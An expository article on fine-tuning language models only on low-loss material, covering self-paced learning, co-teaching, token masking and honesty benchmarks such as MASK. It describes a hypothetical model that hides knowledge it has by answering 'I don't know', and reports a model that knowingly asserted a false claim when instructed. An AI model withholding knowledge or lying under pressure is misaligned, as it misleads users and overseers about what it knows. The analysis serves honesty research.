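# Fine-tuning a language model only on what it already finds easy, and what this does to its honesty

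## How fine-tuning learns from a text, and what dropping the hard parts means

Small-loss selection is a family of methods for training a machine-learning model only on material that it already predicts fairly well. Researchers first used these methods to keep image classifiers from memorising wrongly labelled pictures. More recently, they have applied them to fine-tuning large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In fine-tuning, developers train an already trained model further on a smaller set of prompts and target responses. Depending on the method, they leave out whole examples, single statements or single words that the model predicts poorly.

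A language model fine-tuned only on text it already finds easy gets little practice in saying things it rated as improbable. It might become more honest because it was not trained to state facts for which it has no basis. Or it might only become narrower, ignorant of whatever the training skipped, and neither its test scores nor what it says about itself would show the gap. Telling these outcomes apart requires some idea of what a model learns from a sentence and what "honest" can mean for a language model.

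### One sentence, token by token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. To write a reply, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Training runs the model on text that somebody has already written. At each position, the training program looks up the probability the model gave the token that actually comes next, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise that probability.

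The loss measures how badly the model predicted the text. For a single token it is −log *p*, where log is the natural logarithm and *p* is the probability the model gave the correct token. The loss is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the average loss over all the tokens of the target responses. Perplexity expresses the same measure on another scale, as the exponential of the average loss. For a single token it is 1/*p*, so a probability of 0.4 gives a perplexity of 2.5.

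In this invented example, the prompt is "Tell me about Ada Brown" and the target response is "Ada Brown was born in Hubbard County in 1931". The probabilities below are also made up, and each word counts as one token, though a real system might split "Hubbard" in two.

| Token | Probability | Loss | Token perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| Brown | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| was | 0.80 | 0.22 | 1.25 |
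| born | 0.50 | 0.69 | 2.00 |
| in | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| Hubbard | 0.002 | 6.21 | 500 |
| County | 0.70 | 0.36 | 1.43 |
| in | 0.60 | 0.51 | 1.67 |
| 1931 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 3.33 |

The name is easy to predict because it appears in the prompt, and the grammar is easy because it follows common English patterns. The model predicts the year fairly well but the county very poorly. "Hubbard" alone accounts for two-thirds of the total loss of 9.43.

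Fine-tuning concentrates on such tokens. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that the push training gives to the model's raw score for the correct token has size 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to that token. The push is 0.02 for "Brown" and 0.998 for "Hubbard", about fifty times as much. A developer who drops the hard tokens therefore removes the part of the text from which the model would have learned most.

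### Dropping an example, a claim or a token

The amount of text discarded depends on the size of the pieces the developer scores. Suppose the developer discards any piece with a perplexity above 2.5.

The example as a whole has a perplexity of 2.85, so it is dropped. The model then gets no training on Ada Brown, not even on the year, which it could already partly predict.

The developer scores the sentence's two claims, the birthplace and the birth year, separately. "In Hubbard County" has a perplexity of 9.26 and "in 1931" has a perplexity of 2.36, so the developer keeps only the year and trains on "Ada Brown was born in 1931".

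Scoring each token separately removes "Hubbard" and "1931" and keeps the other seven tokens. Scoring by claim keeps the year only because the easy word "in" lowers the average. The same averaging happens across whole examples, so a very improbable fact can pass the cutoff if it appears in a long, fluent response.

Dropping a token usually means masking it. The token stays in the text that the model reads, so "County" still has "Hubbard" in front of it, but the masked token's loss is left out of training. In the formula, each token's loss is multiplied by *m*, which is 0 for masked tokens and 1 for the rest. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) masks tokens that score high for safety risk, not for loss. It argues that selecting whole examples is coarse, and that selecting tokens keeps the useful parts of a partly bad example. The threshold of 2.5 comes from *Mitigating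 Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025), where it masked roughly 20 to 24% of all tokens, about the same share as the two out of nine in the Ada Brown sentence.

Masking a word does not teach the model to leave that word out. Some methods use a softer version, multiplying each token's loss by its current probability, *p*. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) derives the target probabilities this produces. Ordinary fine-tuning pulls the probability of "Hubbard" towards 1, while the softer rule pulls it towards 2*p* − *p*², which here is 0.004, and leaves the probabilities of other words almost unchanged. A full mask removes the pull on "Hubbard", but the example still trains the model to write "Ada Brown was born in", which it must then complete from what it learned before. Removing the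 whole claim, or the whole example, also removes the training to begin the claim.

Whether the developer trains on easy material first or only on easy material matters as much as the size of the piece. Self-paced learning usually raises the cutoff as training proceeds, so the model eventually trains on "Hubbard", which an easy-only rule never includes. A good result from such a schedule is therefore not evidence that leaving out hard material permanently is harmless.

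The other choice is when to measure the loss. Wu and colleagues score every token once, before training, using the model they are about to fine-tune. Many other methods recompute the scores as the model changes, which lets "1931" come in later if its probability climbs past 0.4. This also creates a feedback loop that can make hard tokens harder instead of only skipping them. *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this by fine-tuning a model on medical questions, weighting each token by its current probability, and tracking the response tokens of 64 held-out examples. The probabilities of tokens that had ranked high at the start rose close to 1, while those of tokens in the lowest groups fell towards zero.

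The same researchers compared the two timings on Llama 2 7B, an older and fairly small model, using 10,000 medical training examples and three tests. Average accuracy was 31.40% before fine-tuning and 33.37% after ordinary fine-tuning. Training only on the more probable half of the tokens gave 27.32% with running scores and 30.59% with scores from the untouched model, both lower than before fine-tuning. Training only on the *less* probable half gave 33.78% and 35.68%, respectively.

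That seems to count against the whole idea, but the data set was small, and Wang and colleagues point out that reweighting can do worse than ordinary fine-tuning in such conditions. A soft preference for probable tokens, with weights fixed beforehand, had the highest accuracy, at 35.81%. The damage therefore seems to come from dropping improbable tokens entirely, rather than from favouring probable ones. Accuracy also doesn't show whether the model fails by making a confident error or by admitting ignorance, and the honesty question depends on that difference.

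### Why anyone would throw the hard parts away

The oldest reason for dropping hard tokens is that some labels are wrong. If a clerk typed 1931 where the register has 1913, a model trained on the register will give the typed year a low probability, and a rule that skips improbable tokens will skip the error. But correct information that is new to the model can also have a low probability, so loss alone can't be used to tell it from an error. Li and colleagues describe two situations that ordinary fine-tuning treats alike: the model is uncertain and the text supplies something valuable, or the model gives high probability to a coherent alternative and the text may be noise.

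If the model gives "Hubbard" a probability of 0.002 in the Ada Brown sentence, the loss is 6.21, whether the model spread the rest thinly over a thousand counties or put 95% on one other county. Some methods therefore also use entropy, which measures how widely the model has spread its probability. A rule that uses loss alone will discard corrections along with errors in the text, most reliably where the model is confidently wrong.

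Another reason to drop the hard tokens is to limit forgetting. Large corrections change weights, the internal numbers that a model also uses for other tasks, so it can lose skills unrelated to the new text. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on a set of short Python problems and found that its scores on tasks outside the training set dropped by 34.71% on average. With the high-perplexity tokens masked, the drop was 0.16%. They trace the benefit to smaller changes in the model's weights. This argument requires only that the masked tokens are hard to learn, so they could still be true.

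The remaining motive for dropping the hard parts is to reduce invented facts, and it is the one that bears on honesty. Suppose the model has seen nothing about Ada Brown before fine-tuning. Training it to answer "Hubbard County" when asked for her birthplace may teach it that fact, but it may also teach it to name a county whenever someone asks for a birthplace, even when it doesn't know the answer. On this hypothesis, the harm comes from *true* sentences stating facts the model doesn't already know, and leaving them out should make it invent less.

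The developer's motive for dropping something affects how to judge the result. The model loses nothing useful when a developer drops a mislabelled year, but dropping Hubbard County to prevent forgetting or invention removes a correct fact, so it then matters how the model behaves when a user asks about it.

### Four models and one question

Suppose we ask four models "Where was Ada Brown born?", and the correct answer is Hubbard County. Three of them have learned nothing about her birthplace. Of these, the lucky guesser answers "Hubbard County", the unlucky guesser answers "Cass County", and the candid model answers "I don't know". The fourth, the withholding model, has learned the correct answer, and a suitable test could elicit it, but in ordinary use this model also answers "I don't know".

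Truthfulness is the share of a model's statements that are true. The lucky guesser scores 100% on this question and the unlucky guesser scores 0%, though they differ only by chance. The other two said nothing about the county, so the question doesn't affect their truthfulness. A model can therefore raise its truthfulness over a thousand questions by not answering the ones it would have got wrong.

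Honesty is agreement between what a model says and what it takes to be true, including saying when it does not know. By that standard only the candid model passes. The lucky guesser spoke the truth and was still not honest, since it presented a guess as a fact. The withholding model made no false statement about Ada Brown but a false one about itself. (Whether "honest" and "dishonest" are quite the right words for a system that may have acquired its silence as a mere habit is open to argument, and the definition needs only the mismatch, not a motive.)

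The candid model and the withholding model both abstain, meaning that they decline to answer or say "I don't know" instead of guessing. When they do, both score zero on coverage, which is how much correct information a model gives. But the withholding model has unexpressed knowledge, which is missing from its ordinary answers but can be drawn out by other means.

The last two terms, selective ignorance and hidden capability gap, describe patterns across many questions. If the developer's cutoff removed rare birthplaces and little else, the model may be weak on rare birthplaces and sound everywhere else, which is selective ignorance. Users can see this weakness if the model answers "I don't know" whenever a rare county comes up. But if the model guesses, and ten of a thousand test questions concern rare birthplaces, missing all ten lowers its score by one percentage point. The weakness is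 a hidden capability gap when neither the average score nor the model's own reports reveal it.

*Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) sorts the answers of models that read images and text into much the same four categories. One is for refusing to give a fact that the model knows, which the paper treats as the "alignment tax". But the paper counts every correct answer as knowledge, even when an earlier check had marked the question as unknown to the model, so it counts lucky guesses as knowledge too.

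### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest attempt to measure honesty separately from accuracy. It uses about 1,500 hand-written scenarios, each built around a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers ask the model about the proposition several times in neutral terms, and if its answers agree, they treat them as its belief. They also pressure the model to say something false, for instance by giving it a role in which the truth is inconvenient. They then measure accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts, and honesty by comparing what the model said under pressure with the belief.

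Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). Part of that fall may come from the honesty score, which is one minus the share of lies. Scale Labs, which co-developed the test, acknowledges on its *MASK* page that the score goes up for models whose beliefs are unclear, because without a stable belief there is nothing to contradict. Ren and colleagues found that larger models answer more consistently, so they have more chances to lie. This weakens the evidence that scale makes models dishonest, but the correlation is still good evidence that knowing more does not make them honest.

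More recent models show the same split. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (May 2026), a safety assessment of a programming model, puts that model's MASK honesty at around 45% and that of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, at 88.3%. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos 5.1 had a net factual score of 0.57, within the margin of error of the best Claude model, but a lower MASK honesty rate than Claude models released since Mythos Preview. When instructed to claim, for example, that the moon landing was faked, the model wrote in its reasoning that the claim was false and the request was low in harm, and then complied.

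MASK concerns lying under pressure, whereas the danger with small-loss selection arises when a user asks an ordinary question and the model lacks the knowledge to answer it. Two other benchmarks come closer to testing this. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked 36 models 6,000 difficult factual questions and advised them to answer only when confident. A correct answer earns a point, an incorrect one loses a point, and abstaining earns zero. Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered the most questions correctly, at 39% each. But of the questions they didn't get right, Grok 4 answered 64% wrongly rather than abstaining, and GPT-5 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus scored higher than both, with 36% correct and fewer wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refused every question would have come fourth under this scoring.

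A model can also know more and guess more at the same time. On this test, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model had 11% higher accuracy than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 6% more hallucinations (confident wrong answers). Models can also succeed equally often but guess at different rates. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark that draws its questions from a database of linked facts, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave correct descriptions 38.80% of the time. Gemma gave false ones in 58.67% of cases and Llama in 30.00%, because Llama abstained far more. *KGHaluBench* takes the equal success rates to mean equal breadth of knowledge. That doesn't follow, because Llama may have been able to answer some of the questions on which it abstained.

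Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) propose that an honest model should assert what it has grounds for, qualify what is uncertain and withhold what it does not know. This definition fits ordinary questions better than MASK's. Their paper, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, uses 3,000 questions they wrote about fabricated people and things, events after a model's training data ends, very obscure facts, and values missing from a document in the prompt. For each model, they report how often it abstained or hedged, how often it avoided an unqualified false statement, and how well its stated confidence matched its accuracy when it did answer. The combined score ranged from 0.31 to 0.81 across 14 models. Nearly all of them could extract information from a document almost without error, so that basic ability does not account for the differences.

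All these comparisons are between finished models that differ in size, data and training, so none isolates the effect of dropping hard material. Their measures can still be applied to the four imaginary models. The MASK column assumes that the question came with some pressure.

| Model | Jackson and colleagues: points | Şenol and colleagues: restraint | Şenol and colleagues: no false assertion | Ren and colleagues: lie? |
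|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky guesser | +1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Unlucky guesser | −1 | 0 | 0 | No, if its guesses vary |
| Candid model | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Withholding model | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |

The candid model and the withholding model get the same result in every column. For MASK this is by design. According to a post announcing *The MASK Benchmark*, the test counts lies of omission as evasion and leaves measuring them to future work. Şenol and colleagues chose questions that the models should be unable to answer, so silence is the right response almost by construction, though when the questions concern obscure true facts, they can't guarantee that the models don't know the answers. So if a developer fine-tunes a model on easy material and it then says "I don't know" more often, a better score on any of these tests could mean that the model has become more candid or that it is withholding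 answers it still has. Telling these apart requires a test that gets at the answer in another way, such as offering the model four counties to choose from.

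## Self-paced learning and co-teaching as ways of choosing easy examples

The first models trained on easy examples sorted pictures or DNA sequences into categories, with no option to answer "I don't know". Researchers could therefore measure their accuracy but not their honesty. This early work still produced the selection rule that developers now apply to language models, the usual explanation of why it works, and the first evidence of how it fails.

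### A switch for every example

*Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models* (Kumar, Packer and Koller, 2010) is about training models that have to infer something hidden, not about handling wrong labels. For example, a car detector might learn from photographs marked only "car" or "no car" and have to work out where in the picture the car is. Training improves such a model in small steps, and it can get stuck at a poor solution that no small step improves. Starting with easy examples helps to avoid this. An earlier method, curriculum learning, also started with easy examples, but somebody had to rank them by difficulty. Self-paced learning ranks them by the model's own current loss.

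Each training example *i* has a switch *v*ᵢ, which is 1 if the example takes part in training and 0 if it doesn't. Its loss is ℓᵢ, which depends on the model's weights. Training looks for the weights and the switches that together make this quantity as small as possible:

Σ *v*ᵢℓᵢ − λ Σ *v*ᵢ

Kumar and colleagues write 1/*K* where later papers write λ, and they add a standard penalty on large weights that does not affect the selection. Switching every example off would minimize the first sum, so the second sum subtracts λ for every example left on.

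A single example contributes *v*ᵢ(ℓᵢ − λ) to the total. This term is negative when the switch *v*ᵢ is 1 and the loss is below λ, so the total is lowest when the switch is 1 for examples with loss below λ and 0 for those with loss above it. The procedure alternates between setting the switches by this rule with the weights fixed and training the weights on the switched-on examples with the switches fixed.

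Putting the best switch setting back into the formula removes the switches altogether. An example then contributes ℓᵢ − λ if its loss is below λ, and zero otherwise. Adding the constant λ to every contribution doesn't change which weights are best, and it leaves

Σ min(ℓᵢ, λ)

which is the ordinary loss with a cap at λ. Meng, Zhao and Jiang (2015), in *What Objective Does Self-paced Learning Indeed Optimize?*, proved that for a fixed λ the alternating procedure never increases this capped loss. *On Convergence Property of Implicit Self-paced Objective* (2017) added a proof that, under weak conditions, the procedure converges to a point where the slope is zero.

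Training moves the weights according to the slope of the loss. Above the cap the loss is flat, so an example there exerts no pull on the weights, however far above the cap it is. Five invented examples show the effect of two different caps:

| Example | Loss | Switch at λ = 1 | Capped loss at λ = 1 | Switch at λ = 2 | Capped loss at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
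| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| D | 1.8 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.8 |
| E | 4.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 7.4 | 3 on | 3.6 | 4 on | 5.4 |

At λ = 1, cutting E's loss from 4.0 to 3.0 doesn't lower the capped total, because E's capped loss stays at 1.0. For the same reason, raising E's loss doesn't increase the capped total. Suppose a change to the weights lowers A's loss from 0.2 to 0.1 and raises E's from 4.0 to 9.0. The ordinary total rises by 4.9, but the capped total falls by 0.1, so training on the capped loss favors this change. The model can therefore lose what it had partly learned about E.

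An excluded example can come back. If training on A, B and C brings D's loss below 1, D is included in the next round. This is likely when D has something in common with the other three. If E is an isolated fact, training on the others doesn't lower its loss.

### Postponed or lost

In the original method, Kumar and colleagues initially set λ so that training included more than half of the examples, then raised it by 30% each round until training included them all. Starting from λ = 1, if the losses in the table stayed fixed, D would enter after the third increase, when λ is 2.20, and E after the sixth, when λ is 4.83. The last round is ordinary training on all the data, so the easy examples affect only where that round starts.

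The results fit this account. On the task of finding which noun phrases in a document refer to the same thing, self-paced learning reached a significantly better value of the training objective than the standard algorithm in 11 of 40 runs, and a significantly worse one in a single run. Kumar and colleagues also classified DNA sequences by whether they bind to a given protein. The two methods' test errors differed by no more than about 0.6 percentage points for four of the five proteins. For the fifth, the standard algorithm had got stuck, and self-paced learning cut the error from 35.42% to 30.84%. These gains came from postponing hard examples rather than leaving them out.

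Researchers soon also wanted the method to resist wrong labels. Meng and colleagues explain that it does so because badly mislabelled examples have losses above the cap, and so don't affect the model's updates. This protection lasts only while the cap stays below those losses. As λ grows, the capped loss turns back into the ordinary loss, and the model trains on the wrong labels along with the hard but correct examples. To keep the protection, a developer has to stop raising λ early, which permanently excludes any examples still above the cap. In the example above, stopping after five increases leaves λ at 3.71 and excludes E.

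In these terms, the perplexity threshold of 2.5 that Wu and colleagues used for language models is a λ of 0.92 that never rises.

### Why a low loss can mean a correct label

Dropping high-loss examples removes wrong labels only if wrong labels have high losses. A large network can memorise an entire training set, errors included, and its loss is then close to zero on every example. The rule can still work earlier in training, because networks tend to learn correct labels before they memorise wrong ones.

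In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a small network 100 times, each time from different random starting settings and for a single pass through the data. With real data, the network classified many examples correctly in nearly every run and others incorrectly in nearly every run. With random data, the examples differed much less in difficulty. The researchers then replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) with random ones. Accuracy on held-out pictures peaked before the networks had fitted their training labels, and fell as they went on to fit the random ones.

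A network probably learns the correct labels first because many examples share the same regular patterns. Thousands of pictures of the digit 9 push the weights in much the same direction, while one 9 labeled "4" pushes against them. This creates a period when the correct labels already have low losses and the wrong ones still have high losses, and selection by loss has to happen then.

The finding that networks learn random labels late doesn't show that everything they learn late is random. The single-pass experiment also found real examples that the network got wrong from almost every starting point. This distinction matters a great deal for factual text. No pattern in other people's biographies predicts that Ada Brown, from the previous section, was born in Hubbard County, so a model can learn this only by memorising it, exactly as it would a false birthplace.

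The networks in these experiments also started from random weights. A language model has already been pretrained on an enormous amount of text, so its losses at the start of fine-tuning depend largely on that text. A low loss may mean that a statement follows a regular pattern or that it is common on the internet, so a popular misconception could pass the cutoff more easily than a little-known fact.

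### How co-teaching works

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, built a training method around the period in which loss is informative. It uses two networks with the same design but different random starting weights. For each batch of 128 pictures:

1. Both networks compute their loss on every picture in the batch.
2. Each network lists the pictures on which its own loss is lowest, up to a set share of the batch called the keep rate.
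3. The first network trains on the second network's list, and the second trains on the first's.

The keep rate falls over the first ten epochs, an epoch being one full pass through the training data. In epoch *T* it is

*R*(*T*) = 1 − τ · min(*T*/10, 1)

where τ is the estimated share of wrong labels. If that share is 45%, the keep rate drops by 4.5 percentage points per epoch until it reaches 55%, and it stays there for the rest of the 200 epochs. Each network then learns from about 70 pictures in every batch.

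This schedule is the reverse of the one in self-paced learning. Co-teaching starts with all the examples, on the grounds that a new network can't yet have memorised the errors, and keeps fewer of them as the risk of memorising grows. The network trains on hard examples briefly at the start and may not train on them again in the remaining 190 epochs.

Co-teaching uses two networks because a single network reinforces its own mistakes. Suppose a network gives a low loss to a picture of a cat labelled "dog". If it selects its own training examples, it keeps the picture and trains on it, which lowers the loss further and makes the picture more likely to be selected again. The procedure cannot expose the error, because the wrong label has helped train the network used to select examples. Han and colleagues compare this to students checking their own exam papers.

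With two networks, when one selects the mislabelled cat picture, the other trains on it. This second network started from different weights and probably makes different mistakes. Selecting the picture doesn't by itself lower the first network's loss on it. The error can still return to the first network if the second learns the wrong label and then selects the picture too. Han and colleagues expect the error to weaken along the way, but they offer this as an intuition and leave the theory to later work.

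### What the accuracies show

Han and colleagues corrupted the labels of correctly labelled pictures in two ways. In symmetric noise, the wrong labels are spread evenly over all the other classes. In pair noise, all the mislabelled pictures from a class get the same wrong label, as if annotators kept mistaking one breed of dog for a similar breed. The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test pictures, averaged over the last ten epochs. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes. The single network that selects its own training examples is a version of MentorNet, a method described below.

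| Pictures and label noise | Ordinary training | One network, own selection | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pair 45% | 56.52% | 80.88% | 87.63% |
| MNIST, symmetric 50% | 66.05% | 90.05% | 91.32% |
| MNIST, symmetric 20% | 94.05% | 96.70% | 97.25% |
| CIFAR-10, pair 45% | 49.50% | 58.14% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | 48.87% | 71.10% | 74.02% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | 76.25% | 80.76% | 82.32% |
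| CIFAR-100, pair 45% | 31.99% | 31.60% | 34.81% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 50% | 25.21% | 39.00% | 41.37% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 20% | 47.55% | 52.13% | 54.23% |

With symmetric noise, most of the benefit comes from small-loss selection itself, and the second network adds between half a point and three points. With pair noise, the second network adds more than 14 points on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 a single network that selects its own examples does no better than ordinary training. Small-loss selection is good at removing scattered mistakes but much weaker against consistent ones, as the order of learning would suggest. When 45% of the pictures in a class carry the *same* wrong label, the errors form a regular pattern, which a network can also learn early.

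At 20% symmetric noise, the mildest condition, co-teaching was also less accurate on all three datasets than a method that estimates how often each class is mislabeled as each of the others. On CIFAR-100, co-teaching reached 54.23% and the other method 61.87%. But under pair noise, the other method's accuracy fell below 7% on every dataset.

In these tests Han and colleagues gave co-teaching the true noise rate, which a developer would normally have to estimate. They also varied the share of examples dropped. On MNIST with 45% pair noise, dropping 45% gave 87.63% accuracy, as in the table, while dropping about 56% gave 97.89% and dropping about 68% gave only 69.47%. Since only 45% of the labels were wrong, dropping 56% must have removed some correctly labelled pictures too, yet accuracy rose by ten points. MNIST has thousands of pictures of every digit, so a model can still learn what a 9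 looks like after some correct examples are dropped. But if a training set gives Ada Brown's birthplace only once, dropping that example leaves the model no other example to learn it from.

### Two attempts to stop a model confirming its own errors

*MentorNet* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) uses a separate network to select examples. This "mentor" gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, based on the example's loss, how that loss compares with a running average, the label, and how far training has progressed. The mentor can approximate a fixed rule such as self-paced learning, or learn its own rule from examples whose labels people have verified.

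The learned rule did best. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels randomised, a large image network reached 69% accuracy with ordinary training, 85% with self-paced learning and 89% with a mentor trained on 5,000 correctly labelled pictures. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 45%, 55% and 68%, and the mentor was trained on the same CIFAR-10 pictures.

Self-paced learning sometimes did worse than no selection at all. With a smaller network and 80% label noise on CIFAR-10, it reached 33% accuracy, against 42% for ordinary training. On a 50-class set of web images with naturally occurring label errors, it reached 57.6%, against 58.5% for ordinary training and 63.8% for MentorNet. MentorNet's advantage on the CIFAR datasets came partly from information about which labels were correct, which the trained network's own loss doesn't contain.

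*How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2019) found that co-teaching's two networks gradually come to agree during training. The networks then select the same examples, so the method works like one network selecting for itself. The paper's modified version, co-teaching+, first keeps only the examples on which the two networks predict different classes, then applies the small-loss exchange to those. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, this raised accuracy from 37.09% to 41.19% under 50% symmetric noise but lowered it from 27.41% to 26.54% under 45% pair noise.

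The disagreement filter removes examples that both networks already get right, so co-teaching+ trains on the easier examples among those the networks disagree on, rather than the easiest examples overall. Yu and colleagues also tested a method that used disagreement without small-loss selection, and it reached only 22.61% accuracy under the 50% symmetric noise. The networks needed examples they disagreed on, but they also needed some protection from the wrong labels among them.

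### Where small-loss selection stands now

Image researchers still use the rule, usually with additions. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) describes it as widely adopted and lists newer criteria, such as comparing an example with its neighbours in the network's internal representation. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) describes an unavoidable trade-off in choosing λ, since a higher cutoff lets in more wrong labels and a lower one excludes more correct ones. It uses a second criterion to look for correct labels among the rejected examples.

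Co-teaching is also still in use. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) considers it for separating real changes in the night sky from false detections. One drawback, according to the paper, is that the user has to specify in advance how much data to drop. Another is that co-teaching selects across the whole batch, while the astronomers' wrong labels are mostly in one class, so it may throw away informative examples from the clean class.

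The strongest recent evidence against treating low loss as a sign of a correct label comes from models that have already had general training, as language models have before fine-tuning. In *Beyond Small-Loss*, Li and Wang (2026) froze large pre-trained vision models and trained only a small classifier on top to recognise skin conditions, using data in which they had planted wrong labels. The loss distributions for correct and wrong labels overlapped by 53% to 61%.

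When Li and Wang reassigned 40% of the labels at random, 95.2% of the labels in the lowest-loss 39% of examples were correct. When they changed the labels to medically similar conditions instead, this fell to 82.2% for a selection of about the same size, and to 68.4% when the selection grew to around 60% of the data. Choosing examples at random would have given 60%, since 60% of all the labels were correct. In the same setting, co-teaching had lower average accuracy across the conditions than ordinary training because it failed to learn the rarest ones.

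It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. Fine-tuning usually changes weights inside the model or inside small modules added to it, and Li and Wang, citing earlier work on images, put the overlap for that kind of training at 20% to 30%. But errors in text are often plausible, such as a neighbouring county or a similar drug, and those were the errors that were hardest to detect from loss.

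Several methods use small-loss selection to train language models. One is loss truncation, which drops high-loss sentences when training a model to generate text. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) describes a method closer to co-teaching for training reward models. Reward models score a chatbot's responses during its training, and they learn from pairs of responses in which somebody has marked the better one. Two reward models each select the 70% to 80% of pairs on which their loss is lowest, and each trains on the other's selection. In every epoch, both train on these pairs in order, from clear cases to close ones.

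With 40% of the pairs deliberately reversed, accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 64.42% with ordinary training to 74.36%. Zhang and colleagues also let a single reward model filter the pairs by its own loss. That model reached 67.56%, the lowest of the variants they compared, lower even than a single model that saw the pairs in order of difficulty with no filter. This is direct evidence that self-confirmation harms language models as well as image classifiers.

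Dropping hard examples often helps in preference training. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) reports that including overly difficult preference pairs lowered the win rate of the resulting chatbots by 9.4%. Zhang and colleagues inspected their ambiguous pairs by hand and found a number in which people also had trouble telling the two responses apart. Such a pair may have no right answer, so a model loses little by skipping it. A model can lose more by skipping a hard factual statement, which does have a right answer, so the benefit of filtering preference pairs is weak support for filtering facts.

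Some recent methods for ordinary fine-tuning keep every example. In *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025) give more weight to easy examples, meaning those on which the original model has a low loss. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, on mathematics problems. Compared with standard fine-tuning, their method lowered accuracy on a separate mathematics test by 0.8% but preserved 5.4% more accuracy on the kinds of data the model had seen in its original training. They also show, in a simplified linear model, that the weighting stalls learning in some directions. They consider this a benefit because it limits overfitting to the new task, but the model also learns less of whatever lies in those directions.

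*Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that trains a small "student" model to imitate the worked solutions of stronger models. When no worked solutions are available for judging difficulty, the method orders the problems by the student's own loss, starting with the lowest. The student still trains on the hard problems later, as in Kumar and colleagues' original method.

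## What models trained on low-loss examples fail to learn

A word or label can have a high loss for at least five reasons, and a developer would want to treat them differently. The table gives an invented example of each. In every row, the model gives the italicised word a probability of 0.02, so the loss is 3.91 and the token perplexity is 50.

| Cause of the high loss | Training text | Cost of skipping the word |
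|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | The capital of Australia is *Sydney*. | None |
| Rare but correct case | The scan shows the patient's heart on the *right*. | An exception to a rule |
| Hard but learnable case | 17 × 24 = *408* | Practice at multiplication |
| Unpredictable choice among good answers | For dinner, you could make *risotto*. | Almost none |
| Fact the model lacks | Ada Brown was born in *Hubbard* County. | The fact |

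A cutoff on the loss keeps all five words or drops all five.

Entropy, which measures how spread out the model's probability is, separates some of these cases. It is high before "risotto", because many dishes would do for dinner, and low before "Sydney" and "right", because the model puts nearly all its probability on "Canberra" and "left". *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) proposes giving less weight to high-entropy tokens, which other words could easily replace, and keeping a strong emphasis on low-entropy positions, where it regards mistakes as critical failures. But *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that tokens with both low entropy and low probability often involve specific entities or errors in the data, and it treats them as a primary source of forgetting. The two papers value much the same tokens in opposite ways. "Sydney" and "right" show how both can have a point,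 because entropy can't distinguish a model that is confidently wrong from a text that is wrong.

### Why rare cases have to be memorised

Feldman (2019) argued mathematically in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that skipping unusual examples lowers accuracy. Real data contain a few common kinds of example and many rare ones, such as pictures of a rarely photographed bird species. Many of these rare kinds appear exactly once in a training set. If a learner can't infer the label of such an example from the rest of the data, it can get that label right only by memorising it.

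Whether memorising is worthwhile depends on how often the kind turns up later. If it makes up about 1/*n* of all cases, memorising its one example raises accuracy by about 1/*n*. If it is a freak that will hardly ever recur, memorising gains nothing. A single example looks the same either way, so a learner that avoids memorising freaks also misses useful rare cases. Feldman puts a price on this:

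expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of once-seen examples the model gets wrong

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a kind and E is an average over the possible frequencies. A kind with frequency α appears exactly once with probability *n*α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ₁ is the average frequency of the kinds that appeared once. For each of these kinds that the model fails to learn, its error rate on future cases rises by τ₁ on average.

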